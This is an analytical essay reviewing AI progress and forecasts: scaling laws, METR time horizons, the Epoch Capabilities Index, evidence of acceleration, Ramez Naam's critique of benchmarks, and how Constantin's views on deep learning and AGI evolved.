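| Computing power | Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.227 |
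| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.85 | 0.160 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.113 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the loss above E. Constantin's image charts showed the same pattern, with log error falling by a roughly equal amount each time computing power was multiplied by a fixed factor. Her account of deep learning as a way to convert computing power into better performance therefore holds up well for language.

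It needs two amendments. The network's design affects the rate of conversion, as the comparison with LSTMs shows. Moore's law supplied only part of the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, whereas doubling every two years is only 1.4-fold a year. Much of the growth must have come from developers using more chips, or using them for longer.

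For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. Chinchilla used about the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, but had a quarter as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

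The 2022 recipe of about 20 tokens per weight minimises the loss for a given training budget, but that budget doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than this, because small models are cheap to run.

The formula is also less certain than it once seemed. The 2024 replication found significantly different constants, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further the predicted run is from the runs used to fit it. The last row of the table is therefore best read as an illustration.

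Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from text prediction, so the smooth trends of text prediction should not be expected to carry over unchanged to models that learn to reason. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the share of problems a model solves rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off at a ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most training runs stop well before the ceiling, in a range where each doubling of computing power improves performance by about the same amount. In that range, predictions for up to twice the computing power were highly reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning.

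### Two measures of broader ability

Constantin looked for estimates of how well systems generalise across domains and found none. Two measures now cover a much wider range of work than any benchmark she had.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons for AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Because task length is measured in human time, a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

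The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, with a shrinking doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person.

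The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It builds on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a version for a related mathematics index, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)). θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

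The method estimates models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty together, so it can keep tracking progress on a harder benchmark once models max out an easier one. That removes the ceiling that distorted many of the charts from Constantin's time.

Neither measure fully answers her question. The time horizon mostly covers software tasks, and training aimed at the tested subjects can raise a model's index score. Measuring transfer would require training a system in one domain and testing it in another.

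### Has progress accelerated?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four metrics for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each metric, it compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This guards against favoring a flexible curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

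Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. In this fit, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain. In her image and speech data, by contrast, Constantin saw a jump but no lasting change of pace.

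WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have trained them for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the trend analysis could have missed a change in pace.

The three accelerating metrics focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Its data also cannot isolate the cause of the acceleration, because developers increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each answer at about the same time.

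A second speed-up may have followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews from eleven weeks at the company. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so the doubling does not just repeat Epoch AI's finding.

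EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is uncertain, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a figure of 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, to explain the gap. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

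METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this figure that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Largely for that reason, they moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers forward to 2027.

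### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on AI's performance on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

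The contrast is smaller at lower reliability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, many times longer than 12 minutes. In real work, agents seem to fail fairly often on short tasks and succeed fairly often on long ones, so a task's length is a poor guide to how difficult it is for them. The estimate of two or three hours is still far below the extrapolated 50% horizon, which must be longer than 26.7 hours.

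In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The last could matter a great deal at 80% success, because if a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could do no better than 80% on them.

OpenAI had also given a more favourable picture in September, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's figures, since a system can complete some long tasks without being reliable on ordinary ones.

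METR's newer tests support part of Naam's case. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time horizon work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

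## How have Constantin and others revisited the argument?

In January 2017 Constantin suspected that deep learning suited images and sound better than symbols. Two years later OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that wrote passages in the style of news reports, fantasy novels and school essays. In a February 2019 post, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin called its writing "disturbingly good". She now distinguished between effortless pattern recognition and explicit reasoning, which takes attention, as she had first done in October 2017. Machine learning could recognize patterns in text as well as images, but it generally still could not reason explicitly.

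One of OpenAI's GPT-2 samples reports the discovery of a herd of unicorns. A scientist names them "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, and the next sentence calls them four-horned. Someone concentrating notices that the number of horns has changed and that the name of a Roman poet has nothing to do with horns, while someone skimming gets the tone of a science press release and notices nothing wrong. Constantin admitted that she would have missed such errors if she had only skimmed, and a few of her acquaintances found no faults even when asked to look. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, against people "on autopilot".

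She also drew a conclusion about people, which is where the title comes from. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that much human talk relies on knowing which words tend to go together, without a deeper grasp of the subject. Constantin agreed. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. Some readers replied that they could usually tell how clever someone was from casual talk, and she accepted that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed.

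This part of the post relies on anecdotes. The point about GPT-2 is stronger, because anyone can check the contradictions in the samples, which were the best OpenAI could pick. But it covers only one model, and Constantin gave no reason why a larger one could not keep the number of horns consistent.

### Doubts about agency

By April 2023 the debate had moved on to whether advanced AI would kill everyone. In *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, Constantin explained that she was not worried because she thought AI with agency, the ability to pursue goals coherently and persistently, was more than ten years away. She argued that an agent needs a model of the world and an understanding of cause and effect to work out what its actions would lead to. Its goals must also stay the same when its way of representing the world changes. Her example was a chess engine trained on one format for describing the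 board, which generally could not apply its knowledge to another format. This extends her 2017 point that a concept should stay the same when image resolution changes.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed several steps in the argument. One pointed out that engineers can easily connect a chess network to a vision network, so that the pair plays from pictures of the board. Another replied that this makes two systems joined by extra code, and that the chess engine still cannot read images. The reply is fair, but joining systems this way may let a developer get around the problem without solving it.

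Another reader thought that AI could easily learn about cause and effect from video games, where it can act and see the results. The reader also expected investment to grow so much that leading researchers would soon be working on whatever was missing. Constantin had instead assumed that the necessary advance would have to come from a few independent dreamers, and that it might be possible to talk them out of promoting their ideas.

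### The end of Moore's law

In 2017 Constantin had valued deep learning for turning Moore's law into better performance. Her 2023 article *The Transistor Cliff*, in Asterisk's *03*, the magazine's issue on AI, asks what would happen to AI if Moore's law ended. She broke down the computing power used to train a model as follows:

computing power = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation

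Utilisation is the share of time that processors spend calculating. The biggest models already took about six months to train, so she saw little room for longer runs. Peak speed had risen mainly because transistors had shrunk, and she expected two physical limits to stop the shrinking by about 2030. Heat makes very small transistors switch on and off at random, and manufacturers cannot use light to etch features much smaller than its wavelength. Specialised chips and stacked layers of transistors might allow further gains.

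Memory set a tighter limit. Processor speed had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, but the rate at which memory delivers data had risen only 30-fold. A six-month training run at 60% utilisation spent about two and a half months moving data. The recent trend implied that computing power would grow 631-fold by 2030, but Constantin calculated that it could grow only 3-fold by then, and 17-fold by 2040, if developers let the time spent moving data no more than double. She wrote that this would mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040".

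The calculation is too strict. A 30-fold increase in memory speed over 20 years is about 3.3-fold over seven years and 18-fold over 17, so her limits roughly match that growth alone. Letting the transfer time double would double both limits. More importantly, each GPU in a data centre has its own memory, so a developer who buys more GPUs also gets more total memory speed, although the GPUs then spend more time exchanging data.

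Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year, which means it triples about every eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, but you can't tell from a model's name how much computing power went into it.

Constantin's concern about transistors has held up better. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* finds that the densest chips have only about 35% more transistors per unit of area than Apple's M1, and concludes that the evidence favours the view that Moore's law is running into trouble. Computing power for AI kept growing anyway, largely because developers bought more chips.

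The memory limit was also only one of Constantin's scenarios. She wrote that better algorithms could loosen it, and that computing power might then grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030. Even if scaling stopped, she thought AI might stagnate or speed up, because progress would depend on things less predictable than Moore's law.

### The change of mind

In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew the main argument of her April 2023 post. Her references to recent robotics investments place the new post in mid-2024. She had doubted that machine learning was on track to acquire the "special sauce" that makes human intelligence unique. She now thought the industry would probably create real minds, as fully intelligent as people, sooner or later, but she gave no date or numerical probability.

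Constantin's view of the industry had changed, and she cited no new benchmark result or discovery about neural networks. Her main example was robotics. In 2017 she had thought that deep learning might do well there, but she later doubted that anyone would pay for it. Training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and robots trained with AI could not compete on price with conventional industrial ones. She wrote that she felt "a little silly about this" after Figure AI raised $675 million and Skild reportedly raised almost $300 million to build a general model for robots.

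Constantin had also thought the field punished anyone who departed from the usual approach. But Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people with similar ambitions were finding funding. She had also assumed that anyone with enough insight to take AI beyond what scaling could offer would see that building a superintelligent machine was a terrible idea. She had since met capable people who wanted to build one.

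Behind these mistakes she saw a more general one. She had watched useful technologies such as nuclear power and gene therapy stall, and had concluded that people often fail to do things that are possible and valuable. She had overlooked how selection favors groups that work effectively when whoever builds the most powerful technology stands to make a huge sum of money, even though individuals may be lazy or narrow-minded. Difficulty, cost and strangeness then only delay the technology, unless someone prohibits it by force.

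This is a good argument that companies will try many approaches, but a weaker one that any of them will succeed. Figure AI's funding shows that investors will pay for an attempt to build such robots, which Constantin had doubted, but not that the robots will work well enough to sell, let alone that the same methods lead to a mind.

Constantin did not mention the 2017 essay in the post, and she kept much of her earlier technical argument. She still rejected the idea that people are basically big language models and distinguished "blind" scaling from the insight needed to go beyond it. Her new position was therefore compatible with her February 2017 view that strong AI would need a conceptual breakthrough, but she had become more confident that someone would look for one and get the money to pursue it.

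Constantin also still doubted that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent physical things that work first time. She wrote that an LLM trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology, and that no version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, would replace laboratory experiments in biotechnology. She was willing to bet that every drug entering clinical trials would have been tested outside a living body before it was tested in animals. This prediction is easier to check than anything in the 2017 essay, although it has no end date.

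Her other doubt was about agency, which she said she did not fully understand. She thought it might include awareness of one's own existence, and that an AI would need this before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. She believed no model of the time had it. She had no settled opinion on what would follow if someone did build AGI.

### How others used the 2017 essay

Eckersley and Nasser made the clearest direct use of the January 2017 essay, drawing partly on its data to build a collection of AI results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They improved on Constantin's comparison of translation scores by charting each language pair separately and marking which test set each English-to-German score came from.

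They had no better answer to her question about how well systems generalise from one domain to another. They proposed testing generality by whether a single system could solve every other solved problem in the collection, and marked this as unsolved. For transfer between arcade games, they left only rough ideas, such as training a program on one shooting game and testing it on another, and noted that these needed clearer definitions. The project stopped after 2017.

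A self-described amateur commenting in a blog discussion of AI risk called the follow-up, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, a favourite argument that existing methods would not scale up to AI that transforms society. The commenter added that people who agreed should not relax, because the missing breakthroughs could come at any time. There seems to be no published reassessment of the January essay itself.

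### Two later reviews of AI forecasts

Two forecasters published reviews of their own predictions in 2026. Neither review assesses Constantin, but both show how accurate predictions with numbers and dates have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

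| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
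| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%.

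Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, so they were not too cautious about everything. The first three measures in the table are benchmarks, so Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work applies to them.

Todd gave two main reasons for his errors. He had been unsure whether the faster trend after 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Constantin had corrected her reading of ImageNet for a similar reason.

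Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went slightly higher in case the faster recent trend continued. She reviewed the forecast less than two months later, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already about halfway to 24 hours. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

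She also questioned whether the measure would still make sense at that length, since most projects that take months split into pieces that take a week or two. If every large project split that cleanly, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably would not work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, and dividing six months of work that precisely might itself take two months.
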